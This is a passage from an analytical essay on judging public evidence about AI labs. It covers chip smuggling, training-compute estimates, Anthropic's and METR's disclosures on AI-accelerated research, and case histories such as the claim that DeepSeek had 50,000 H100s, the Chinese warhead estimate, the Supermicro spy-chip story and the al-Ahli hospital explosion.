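Records sometimes show where the hardware ended up. According to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026), Chinese loan documents list a rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Shanghai as security for a $14 million loan. Gigabyte, a server maker, says it shipped the racks to Malaysia legally. This is unusually specific evidence of where chips went, but a few such cases aren't enough to estimate the total number smuggled.

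### What Jensen Huang's testimony added

On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee under oath that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) notes that he had long denied this. His reversal is good evidence that smuggling happens, because admitting it hurts Nvidia, but he did not give a total for the number of chips smuggled.

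The testimony is weaker evidence about Megaspeed. Huang said that Nvidia learned at some point after 2024 that Megaspeed didn't want it to look into some of the chips at Megaspeed's data centers, and that Nvidia put the company on a "no-sell" list in June 2025. Megaspeed may have been hiding that chips were missing. But if Nvidia couldn't inspect everything, some of the 50,000 chips may have been in Malaysia all along.

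*Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), the written version of his testimony submitted to the committee, refers to "recent media reports" about "possible diversion" by Megaspeed. Huang also told senators that Nvidia was learning about Megaspeed's affiliates from the press. Citing the testimony as confirmation of those reports would therefore be circular reporting.

Careless paraphrases can also turn an allegation into a fact. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, writes that Huang claimed he "did not know that Megaspeed was diverting chips". That wording implies that Megaspeed was diverting them. In his written statement, Huang said he "did not believe" it was, which leaves open whether it was.

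McGuire is right that the most important unanswered question is how many chips went where. McGuire wants investigators to get the numbers from Nvidia and its customers. With a 25% detection rate, the total in the simple calculation above would fall from 610,000 to about 430,000 H100e if none of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips went to China, and rise to about 790,000 if all of them did.

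## Assessing a lab's models and training compute from outside

Counting a company's chips, legal or smuggled, doesn't show what the company did with them. A lab can use its compute to serve customers, run experiments or do one big training run, and it rarely publishes the split. Outsiders have to estimate each model's training compute separately, and they can check very few of these estimates.

### Three ways to estimate training compute

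If a developer discloses the size of a model and of its training data, the estimate takes one line:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A rule of thumb estimates training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments the model processes. Each parameter is used in about two operations when the model processes a token, and in about four more when the training software calculates its adjustment. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the estimate counts only those. Suppose Brume, the invented French lab, trained a model that uses 400 billion parameters per token on 50 trillion tokens. By this rule, the run took 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

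An analyst who knows about the hardware instead can use a different formula:

Training compute = chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

Brume's 30,000 H100e, running for 60 days at 40% of peak, also give 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The leading labs keep most of these inputs secret, so outsiders have to guess them, and the errors multiply. If the guesses for chips, time and share of peak are each typically off by a factor of 1.5, and the errors are independent, the estimate is typically off by a factor of two. If all three guesses are too high by that much, the estimate is 3.4 times too high.

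Knowing the size of a lab's fleet does little to narrow estimates of a model's training compute. At 40% of peak, the 1.19 million H100e that Epoch AI attributes to Anthropic at the end of 2025 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 30 hours. Anthropic could have trained a model with ten times that much compute, or a tenth of it, without any visible change in its data centers.

When neither formula works, analysts can infer compute from test results. They plot benchmark scores against compute for models whose compute is known, then read off the compute that matches a new model's score. If a model trained with 10²⁵ operations scores 150 and each tenfold increase in compute adds ten points, a model that scores 160 seems to have used 10²⁶ operations. But a lab with better training methods might reach 160 with a third of that compute, and the analyst would overestimate the compute of every model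 trained with those methods.

### What Epoch AI's confidence field means

Epoch AI's model database has a confidence field for its estimates. Since June 2024, Epoch AI has defined the labels in this field by 90% intervals for the estimated values. A label might mean, for example, a factor of three in either direction. This is an improvement on the "high", "moderate" and "low" of intelligence reports because readers can test it.

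Such a range can be too wide for the decisions that depend on it. An estimate of 10²⁶ with that label would have an interval from 3.3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶, so it couldn't settle whether a model falls under a law with a threshold of 10²⁶. The field also describes each entry separately, so readers can't tell from it that many entries may be wrong in the same direction.

### Two corrections from Anthropic

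Outsiders seem to have made that kind of error about Anthropic. In early 2025 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, published an article about the company's new Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic then told him that the model "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Willison (2025) reproduced Mollick's note about this. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, the kind of arithmetic that these estimates count.

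The training cost provides a rough check on the compute used. Suppose training cost $30 million and an H100 rented for $2 an hour. That would buy 15 million chip-hours. At 40% of peak performance, the chips would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations at 16-bit precision or 4 × 10²⁵ at 8-bit. Anthropic's two statements are therefore consistent with each other, but neither is independent evidence.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that public estimates of the compute used to train the company's models had typically been too high. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ operations, and in many cases "considerably less".

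According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives scores. This matters because a company could otherwise quote only the first stage. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10²⁶. The disclosure therefore doesn't prove that any particular flagship model stayed below that threshold.

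Kaplan's statement can't show whether Epoch AI's intervals were accurate, because it gives only a limit for each model and doesn't identify which estimates were wrong. For example, an estimate of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a model that took 8 × 10²⁵ is 2.5 times the true value, but an interval of a factor of three either way would still contain the true value.

The direction of the errors is more informative, because good central estimates should be too high only about half the time. If the errors were independent, at least nine out of ten such estimates would be too high only about 1% of the time. A shared mistake is a better explanation, perhaps an outdated curve for estimating compute from scores, or a habit of assuming that a lab with a huge fleet of chips runs huge training jobs.

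A shared mistake also makes the intervals less reliable. If each estimate has the random error that a factor-of-three label implies, and all of them are also twice as high as they should be, the share of intervals containing the truth drops from 90% to about 72%. Averaging the estimates wouldn't remove the mistake. Analysts would need to correct the assumption behind it and lower every estimate that depends on that assumption, including those for models Anthropic hasn't mentioned.

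It is less clear how far to lower estimates for other labs. If analysts overestimated how long training runs last, they may have made the same mistake about OpenAI. If Anthropic has unusually efficient methods, applying the same correction to OpenAI would create a new error. Comparisons between the labs are therefore less certain than before, even though one of them has disclosed more.

### How much an interested party's figure should count

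Anthropic knows how much compute its own training runs used, so its figure should outweigh an outsider's inference from benchmarks. But it also has reasons to want people to believe the figure, since a company preparing to sell shares benefits from looking efficient.

Anthropic's interests in regulation are mixed. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, argued that compute is a poorer guide to progress than outsiders expect, because much of the recent gain came from better algorithms (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). A developer that wanted to escape laws based on compute could make the same argument. But since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOPs, which would cover more of its own models, so it is less likely to have published its compute figure to avoid regulation.

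McCandlish also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, but admitted that it can't see their training data. He was in a position to know only about his own company's runs, so a careful writer can provisionally accept what he said about those runs and treat the comparison with competitors as opinion.

The corrections of 2025 and 2026 are consistent, but they don't corroborate each other because both come from the same company. A regulator or auditor with access to the training logs could confirm them. Until one does, it would be fair to write that most Claude models released in 2026 "used less than 10²⁶ operations, according to Anthropic", and to lower older estimates accordingly.

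### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Sometimes a company shows its data to an outsider but doesn't let the outsider publish it. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

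METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that most of the team concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the findings. Readers can see more of the support for some of these findings than for others.

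| METR's conclusion | Uncertainty METR gave | Evidence readers can see |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before | 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising | The benchmark trend, but not most of the strongest evidence |
| Benchmark scores are rising 1.9 times as fast | 1.5 to 2.8 times | The method, the trend and the results of other methods |
| AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up | A substantially uncertain guess | Very little, because Anthropic redacted the reasons |

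Even the benchmark result is less certain than its interval implies. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the speed-up covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. Other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

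METR wrote that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of the bottlenecks that might slow research. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help competitors go faster. METR reported that reason without endorsing it and said readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

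In an earlier review of the company, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had already tried to mark conclusions that depended on private evidence. Like source descriptors, such notes can't replace the evidence, but they show readers which conclusions require the most trust.

There are good reasons to trust METR here. It took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, and it kept control of its conclusions. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's team also hadn't expected a large acceleration, so its change of mind after seeing the data is more persuasive than a finding that matched its predictions would have been.

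The doubling is a well-informed judgment, but a second evaluator should check the claim that AI caused 80% of the speed-up before anyone relies on it. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticized redactions. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", so another evaluator with the same access might have settled on a different number.

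### What Anthropic left out of its August report

METR could also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

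Under Anthropic's safety policy, progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate counts as "dramatically accelerated" if AI is plausibly the cause. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than Anthropic's public wording, "less than two". That wording may have been true, but it left out Anthropic's own doubt, which mattered because the estimate was so close to the threshold.

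In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers of the August report couldn't have known how close the judgment about the threshold was.

### How later writers used METR's numbers

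Within days, other writers drew further conclusions from an assessment whose best evidence they couldn't see. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the project or read the unredacted report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that researchers must be working far more than twice as fast, because their labor is only one of the things that improve a model. If training compute grows at its old rate, doubling the overall rate of progress requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If experiments need labor and compute in equal measure, the speed-up in labor is the square of that, or four to nine times. After allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra estimates a speed-up of about ten times.

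She notes that this "lines up surprisingly well" with reports from Anthropic's staff of a speed-up of about 12 times. Those reports came from informal emoji polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Squaring also magnifies any error in the starting number, so the agreement between 10 and 12 adds little support.

Cotra and Mowshowitz also changed small details. Cotra compares the past year with "the previous twelve months", but METR's baseline was 19 months long. Mowshowitz gives "CI ~1.3x-3x", as if METR had calculated a confidence interval, but METR's team said only that values in that range wouldn't surprise it. Neither error changes the main conclusion, but a reader who found "twice as fast" in all three places would still have only one independent assessment.

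### Did AI speed up Google DeepMind?

Google DeepMind seems to have given two answers within two months on whether AI is speeding up its AI research. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and said that AI was automating some parts of the work while humans remained involved. In late November, the lab's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited "self-improvement" for its recent leap in capabilities and its faster releases. Morris (2026), in a *Financial Times* interview that the newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic, describes this as a technique that lets AI systems develop themselves.

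The two statements can both be true. Suppose a lab's models improved by ten points a year when people did all the research. Good ideas then became harder to find, so people now contribute six points a year and AI contributes four. AI would be a major factor in the gains, even though the lab was improving no faster than before. Google compared the present with the past, while Kavukcuoglu was explaining where the latest gains came from. He also spoke after the launch of Neon, which is newer than the model in the October report.

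They are harder to reconcile as explanations. Argon had scored above Google's usual trend, and Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company attributed this to more compute and organizational investment. Kavukcuoglu partly agreed, saying in the same interview that the lab had chosen the right investments six or seven months earlier and that they had gradually produced results. A headline that quoted only his remark about self-improvement would leave out his comments on investment.

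Each statement was also meant for a different audience. A safety report that found rapid acceleration would raise questions about whether the lab's safeguards were keeping up. Kavukcuoglu was promoting new products a month after investors worried about AI spending had cut Alphabet's market value by half a trillion dollars in a day. His key phrase comes from a reporter's paraphrase and has been translated, so it is weak evidence on its own.

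The October report is the better source on whether progress sped up, because it addresses that question directly. The interview is decent evidence that DeepMind's chief thinks AI now matters to the lab's research. Google could resolve most of the remaining conflict by extending its internal capability measurements to the November models.

### Why rankings describe only released models

Most public comparisons of labs leave out their unreleased models. In the October 23 issue of Epoch AI's newsletter, Mantell and Stewart ranked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra highest on the institute's capability index, with Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 tied below them. The ranking covered models available outside the companies, but by then Anthropic also had stronger ones. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes a chart Anthropic published in December that shows unreleased models from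 August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best released model.

Leaving out unreleased models can change the trend as well as the ranking. Mowshowitz explains that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Adding the internal models makes that much harder to argue and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. To put released and unreleased models on one timeline, METR dated each model by when most employees could first use it.

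"Months behind" figures have the same limit. Mantell and Stewart reported that the best open-weight model scored about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. That is a gap between release dates, for one skill. The gap between the labs themselves depends on how long each of them held its model back:

Gap between labs = gap between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

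Suppose a leading lab finishes a model in December and releases it in March. A follower finishes an equally good one the following September and releases it in October. The public sees a gap of seven months, but the follower finished its model nine months after the leader.

A lab's lag in months can also shrink without the lab catching up, which could mislead policymakers. If the leaders start improving twice as fast, they cover the same difference in capability in half the time, so a lab that was 12 months behind will be only six months behind.

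A lab's poor public performance is also weak evidence about its prospects. In August, SemiAnalysis wrote that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab and that its chances had fallen back to zero. Kavukcuoglu says the lab had already made the investments behind its next models, and Google was back at the top of the rankings in November, according to Morris. SemiAnalysis may have fairly described the Gemini models then on sale, but it was also making a prediction about work it couldn't see.

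Labs have recently begun to publish the pretraining loss of their models, including unreleased ones. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and lower is better. In November OpenAI released its results for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

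That doesn't mean OpenAI's models are becoming capable seven times as fast. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI has evenly spaced units like a thermometer's, so equal changes in a score needn't be equal changes in ability. Kaplan adds that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. OpenAI also measured the loss on text from its own codebase, which outsiders don't have, so they can't repeat the measurement or run another company's model on the same test. The curve therefore can't show which lab is ahead.

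## Case histories of public claims that failed or could not be checked

Journalists and officials widely repeated the following four claims before anyone had checked them. The claims concern a Chinese AI lab's chips, China's nuclear warheads, spy chips in American servers and an explosion at a hospital in Gaza. Only the first is about AI, but all four relied on material that people who assess AI labs also use, such as unnamed sources, web posts, images and other people's numbers.

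### The claim that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s

In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivaled the best American ones. That month Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC, "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s." He added that the lab couldn't talk about them because of US export controls. McKenna (2025) reports the interview in *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek* and notes that Wang had framed the AI race as a war the United States must win.

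Wang gave no source for his remark. Stratechery, Ben Thompson's technology newsletter, guessed that the number came from a November 2024 tweet in which Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, wrote that DeepSeek had "over 50k Hopper GPUs". The H100 is only one of several Hopper chips, and heise's *DeepSeek* also suggested that Wang had misunderstood the term "Hopper".

SemiAnalysis published a fuller estimate on January 31 in *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). It wrote that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, "which is not the same as 50,000 H100, as some have claimed". Gregory Allen, who studies AI policy at a Washington think tank, gave SemiAnalysis's breakdown in his testimony to a House committee, *DeepSeek* (Allen, 2025).

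| Hopper chip | How it differs from the H100 | Could Nvidia legally sell it to China? | SemiAnalysis's estimate for DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | – | Never | 10,000 |
| H800 | Same computing speed, slower links between chips | Until October 2023 | 10,000 |
| H20 | About 15% of the 8-bit speed | Yes, as of January 2025 | 30,000 |

Together these chips have the computing power of about 24,500 H100s. If SemiAnalysis was right, Wang's claim overstated DeepSeek's computing power by a factor of two and its number of banned chips by a factor of five.

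Readers can't check SemiAnalysis's estimate either. According to Allen, the firm cited anonymous industry sources. In the free part of their article, Patel and colleagues write that they "believe" the numbers and refer readers to their paid model for details. They also mention orders for many more H20s, so it is unclear how many of the 30,000 had arrived.

The wording of the claim has also varied. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*, Patel puts the total at "closer to 50,000 GPUs" without naming a generation. That total could include 10,000 older A100s that High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, bought in 2021. High-Flyer and DeepSeek share their chips and use some of them for trading, so it was also misleading to say that "DeepSeek has" them.

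The claim changed again as it spread. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competed with DeepSeek, replied "Obviously" to a clip of the interview but gave no evidence. TechPowerUp, a hardware news site, attributed the figure of 50,000 H100s to DeepSeek's own chief executive, when it was an outsider's accusation. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* called SemiAnalysis's estimate "a finding". By April the estimate had reached Congress through Allen's testimony. He wrote that SemiAnalysis claimed to have evidence of "at least" 10,000 H100s, although Patel and colleagues had written "about". But he also told the committee that the sources were anonymous, so its members could discount the number.

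### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's own disclosures covered far fewer chips. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) describes training V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 H800s. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek explicitly stated that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

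Anyone can test whether that much chip time was enough. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, and the lab trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The main training run took 2.664 million of the chip-hours. At the H800's peak 8-bit speed, the chips could perform 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, and DeepSeek needed only 17% of that. This is easily achievable, and Stratechery also found the number plausible after a similar calculation.

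Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points out in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that outsiders can verify the size of the model but not the number of tokens. The calculation also does not rule out H100s, which would give the same result because their peak speed is the same.

DeepSeek's engineering is better evidence that it used H800s. Its programmers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip just to manage communication between chips. Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery that this makes sense only on chips with slow links. Allen found the argument convincing and credited Thompson, so the two count as one source. Allen also noted that DeepSeek could have trained V3 on H800s and still owned other chips.

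Many people misread the $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek's V3. McKenna's article gives it as the cost of R1. Allen told Congress that it excluded fine-tuning after the main run, but it includes 5,000 chip-hours of it, worth about $10,000. The most common mistake was to treat the figure as everything DeepSeek had spent. Patel and colleagues compared this to mistaking the cost of one item on a product's parts list for the cost of the whole product.

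SemiAnalysis's own figure of $1.6 billion for servers and the $5.6 million figure could both be right, though news stories have often treated them as contradictory. The $5.6 million is the rent for 2,048 chips over about two months, while the $1.6 billion is the price of servers for about 60,000 chips, including the A100s. Patel and colleagues were "confident" only that DeepSeek's hardware had cost more than $500 million, which is a much safer claim than the $1.6 billion in the headlines.

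They also argued that DeepSeek had not disclosed R1's training compute because doing so would reveal a larger fleet. In September 2025 DeepSeek published the number in *Nature*, putting the extra cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000 on H800s. That figure doesn't support the suspicion, though it also comes from DeepSeek.

### Whether officials or Nvidia confirmed the numbers

In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to get around export controls through shell companies in Southeast Asia. The official wouldn't say whether the attempt had succeeded. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek reportedly using shell companies* summarizes the report, in which three other sources said the lab had obtained H100s after the ban, but far fewer than 50,000. Reuters couldn't verify how many H100s DeepSeek had. These accounts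 count against Wang's figure. They are consistent with SemiAnalysis's estimate of 10,000 H100s, but equally consistent with 5,000 or 20,000.

Nvidia told Reuters that its review "indicates that DeepSeek used lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100". Nvidia knows its own sales, but shell companies are meant to hide the real buyer from the seller. Nvidia also had an obvious interest in denying that its chips had reached China illegally.

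The second accusation from an official concerned Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) quotes a senior Trump administration official as saying in February that DeepSeek had trained its next model on them, probably in Inner Mongolia. The official declined to explain how the government knew. Reuters called the statement "confirmation" of an earlier report in The Information, but readers can't tell whether the official had separate evidence. In the same story, two former White House officials already treated the smuggling as fact.

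The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove any technical signs that it had used American chips. That makes the accusation harder to test. If outsiders examine the model and find no signs, the official can say that DeepSeek removed them, but they would also find none if DeepSeek had never used Blackwells.

Neither official gave a number of chips, so their statements don't support the figure of 50,000 H100s. Jensen Huang's Senate testimony doesn't support it either. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him admitting that smuggling happens, but the admission was general and didn't mention DeepSeek.

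In a 2026 letter, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, quotes Nvidia's records of its technical help to DeepSeek, which the committee had obtained. An internal Nvidia report says that "DeepSeek-V3 requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". Those exact words are in the abstract of DeepSeek's paper. Another phrase he quotes from the records, "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware", is in the paper's introduction. Someone at Nvidia presumably copied both, so the letter probably does not independently confirm DeepSeek's figures.

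Nvidia's engineers worked with DeepSeek and may well have known how many chips it was using, but the quoted passages don't show that they did. A support request that described the cluster would be independent evidence. The quoted records only repeat DeepSeek's claim, so a writer who cites the paper, the records and the letter is relying on one source.

Amodei was the most open about his mistake. He had also said "50,000 H100's" in interviews, and in a footnote he called this "a subtly incorrect summary of the reporting". He explained that he had assumed "Hopper" meant the H100, which makes it more likely that Wang had made the same assumption. Amodei wrote that the error didn't change the situation much, but it mattered to his own argument for export controls. He argues that without them DeepSeek would probably have a full fleet of H100s, which is what he had told interviewers it had.

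Wang doesn't seem to have corrected his version, and Reuters' sources were still disputing it five months later. A careful writer could say that SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous sources, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H100s.

### The estimate of 3,000 Chinese warheads

In November 2011 the *Washington Post* reported on a study of China's military tunnels by students at Georgetown University and their teacher, Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official. The study suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads. Most other estimates were between 80 and 400.

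The students had spent three years translating Chinese documents and examining satellite images. They also used blogs and a television drama about Chinese soldiers. Their evidence for the tunnels was fairly good because Chinese state media had described a network about 5,000 kilometers long.

The evidence for the warheads was much weaker. Gregory Kulacki, a China specialist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, traced the Chinese web posts behind the highest estimates to a mid-1990s post on Usenet, an early internet discussion network. That post gave no good evidence for its number, and several Chinese sources that seemed to agree had copied the same guess.

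Before the newspaper story, senior Pentagon officials had read the study, and it had prompted a hearing in Congress. Lawmakers later ordered a report on whether US forces could destroy the tunnels.

Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists argued that China hadn't made enough bomb material for 3,000 warheads. If each warhead needs about 4 kilograms of plutonium, 3,000 would need about 12 tonnes, while outside estimates of China's supply are around two to three tonnes. The Pentagon's later figures are also strong evidence against 3,000. The Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 200s in 2020 and at more than 600 in 2024, after years of rapid expansion.

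The length of the tunnels was not good evidence for the number of warheads. A country with few missiles has a strong reason to build many tunnels, because an enemy then has to guess which ones are empty. Analysts of data centers face the same problem when they can see a building but can't count the chips inside.

Karber had told the *Post* that neither he nor anyone else outside China knew how many warheads it had. Secrecy is a good reason for a wide range, but it doesn't make a number from an unsupported web post as credible as one based on plutonium production.

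### Bloomberg's report of spy chips in servers

In October 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese agents had hidden tiny chips on circuit boards made for Supermicro, the American server company. The chips supposedly gave the agents a way into the computers of almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon.

Bloomberg wrote that 17 people had confirmed parts of the story, and it gave nearly all of them anonymity. Readers couldn't tell how many had seen a chip and how many had only heard about an investigation. If most had got their information from the same secret briefing, they would count as one independent source.

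Joe Fitzpatrick, a hardware security specialist named in Bloomberg's story, later raised doubts about it. He said he had explained to a reporter how such an attack might work in theory, and that the story was strangely close to his hypothetical examples.

Other media around the world repeated the story, and Supermicro's shares fell by about 40% in a day. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied it in unusual detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Supermicro then hired an investigations firm, which tested samples of its boards and found no spy chips.

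None of this is conclusive. The companies had reasons to deny a security breach, Supermicro was paying for the tests, and the agencies didn't say they had examined any boards. But Apple also sent its denial to Congress, where a lie could have had serious legal consequences.

The absence of any publicly shown board with an extra chip is better evidence, because such boards should have turned up somewhere. If each of 30 companies had a 10% chance of finding one and publishing it, the chance that none would do so is about 4%. This assumes the companies would act independently, but a government secrecy order could have silenced them all.

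Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, called for a retraction. Bloomberg stood by the article and has never retracted it. In 2021 it published a longer one, which said that US investigators had been looking into tampering with Supermicro's products for years. Some of its sources spoke on the record, but Bloomberg again did not produce a chip. The claim is unproven and looks improbable, but outsiders can't rule out a smaller incident that the reporters misunderstood or exaggerated.

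### The explosion at al-Ahli hospital

On October 17, 2023, during the war in Gaza, an explosion killed many people at al-Ahli Arab Hospital. Two confident claims followed, both without enough evidence.

The first claim, that an Israeli strike had killed hundreds, came from Palestinian officials in Gaza, which Hamas governed. The *New York Times* ran the headline "Israeli Strike Kills Hundreds in Hospital, Palestinians Say", with the attribution at the end, where readers could easily miss it. The health ministry first announced about 500 deaths and later 471, while US intelligence agencies estimated between 100 and 300.

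The second claim was that a video proved a Palestinian rocket was to blame. Al Jazeera's live broadcast had shown an object exploding in the night sky about five seconds before the blast at the hospital. Israel said the object was a misfired Palestinian rocket.

Al Jazeera's *Hijacking truth*, an interview with the journalism scholar Idrees Ahmad, describes how this theory spread. Anonymous social media accounts claimed to have located the object directly above the hospital. Better-known analysts then endorsed the theory, and the *Wall Street Journal* made a video that, according to Ahmad, said "very conclusively" that the rocket had caused the explosion. The Associated Press published an analysis that Ahmad says relied on the same group of experts. Each endorsement made the theory look better supported but added no independent evidence about where the object had been.

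A single camera can show the direction of a light in the sky but not its distance. The *New York Times* compared footage from several places and concluded that the object was launched from Israel, exploded about two miles from the hospital, and had nothing to do with the blast.

Ahmad compares people who held on to the rocket theory after that to conspiracy theorists, which is too harsh on some of them. The theory is weaker without the video, but the other evidence has to be judged separately. The crater was small for an Israeli bomb, and Palestinian groups had fired rockets nearby around that time. Human Rights Watch concluded in November 2023 that the evidence pointed to a misfired rocket of a type Palestinian groups commonly use, and it called for a full investigation. Other investigators dispute this. Al Jazeera also had a stake in the argument, because it had filmed the video and published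 its own investigation.

In an editors' note on October 23, the *Times* admitted that its early coverage had "relied too heavily on claims by Hamas" and hadn't made clear that nobody could immediately verify them. A day later it published its finding about the video, which undermined the main visual evidence for the opposing account. Ahmad criticizes the newspaper for still writing that a Palestinian rocket might have been responsible, but "might" was right because the analysis had ruled out one object without establishing what hit the hospital.

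### Errors the cases share

GIJN's *Seven Deadly Sins of Bad Open Source Research*, by researchers at the investigative group Bellingcat, lists seven mistakes they often see. Five of them apply to these cases.

| Bellingcat's list | Example from the four cases |
|---|---|
| Leaving out the original source | Wang named none, and the Chinese web posts hid their common origin |
| Letting support for a cause affect the work | People on both sides of the Gaza war favored the account that suited them |
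| Not saving copies of online material | No clear example |
| Missing the context | A long tunnel network can protect a small arsenal |
| Misusing tools or misreading data | Analysts placed the exploding object over the hospital |
| Editing footage | No clear example |
| Racing to be first | Headlines blamed Israel before anyone could verify the cause |

Some of the mistakes Bellingcat gives as examples would be easy to repeat in work on data centers. One user mistook clouds in a satellite image for missile craters. Baseball fans tracked a private jet to Toronto because they thought it was carrying a star player to sign with a new team, but the passenger was a Canadian businessman. Someone who tracks a chip executive's plane to a town with a new data center could also be wrong about who is on board.

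The list is based on experience rather than a count of errors, and most of it is about images of wars. It omits the most damaging mistake in the DeepSeek case, in which writers changed what a figure referred to. They turned Hopper chips into H100s and the cost of one training run into the cost of a whole lab. Comparing the claim with the original wording can catch that kind of error, which footage checks would miss.

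Unnamed sources were central to both the DeepSeek and the Supermicro stories, and readers could not find out what those people had seen. Bellingcat's remedy is to show the evidence so that others can repeat the work, but a reporter who has promised secrecy cannot do this.

### Evidence made with AI

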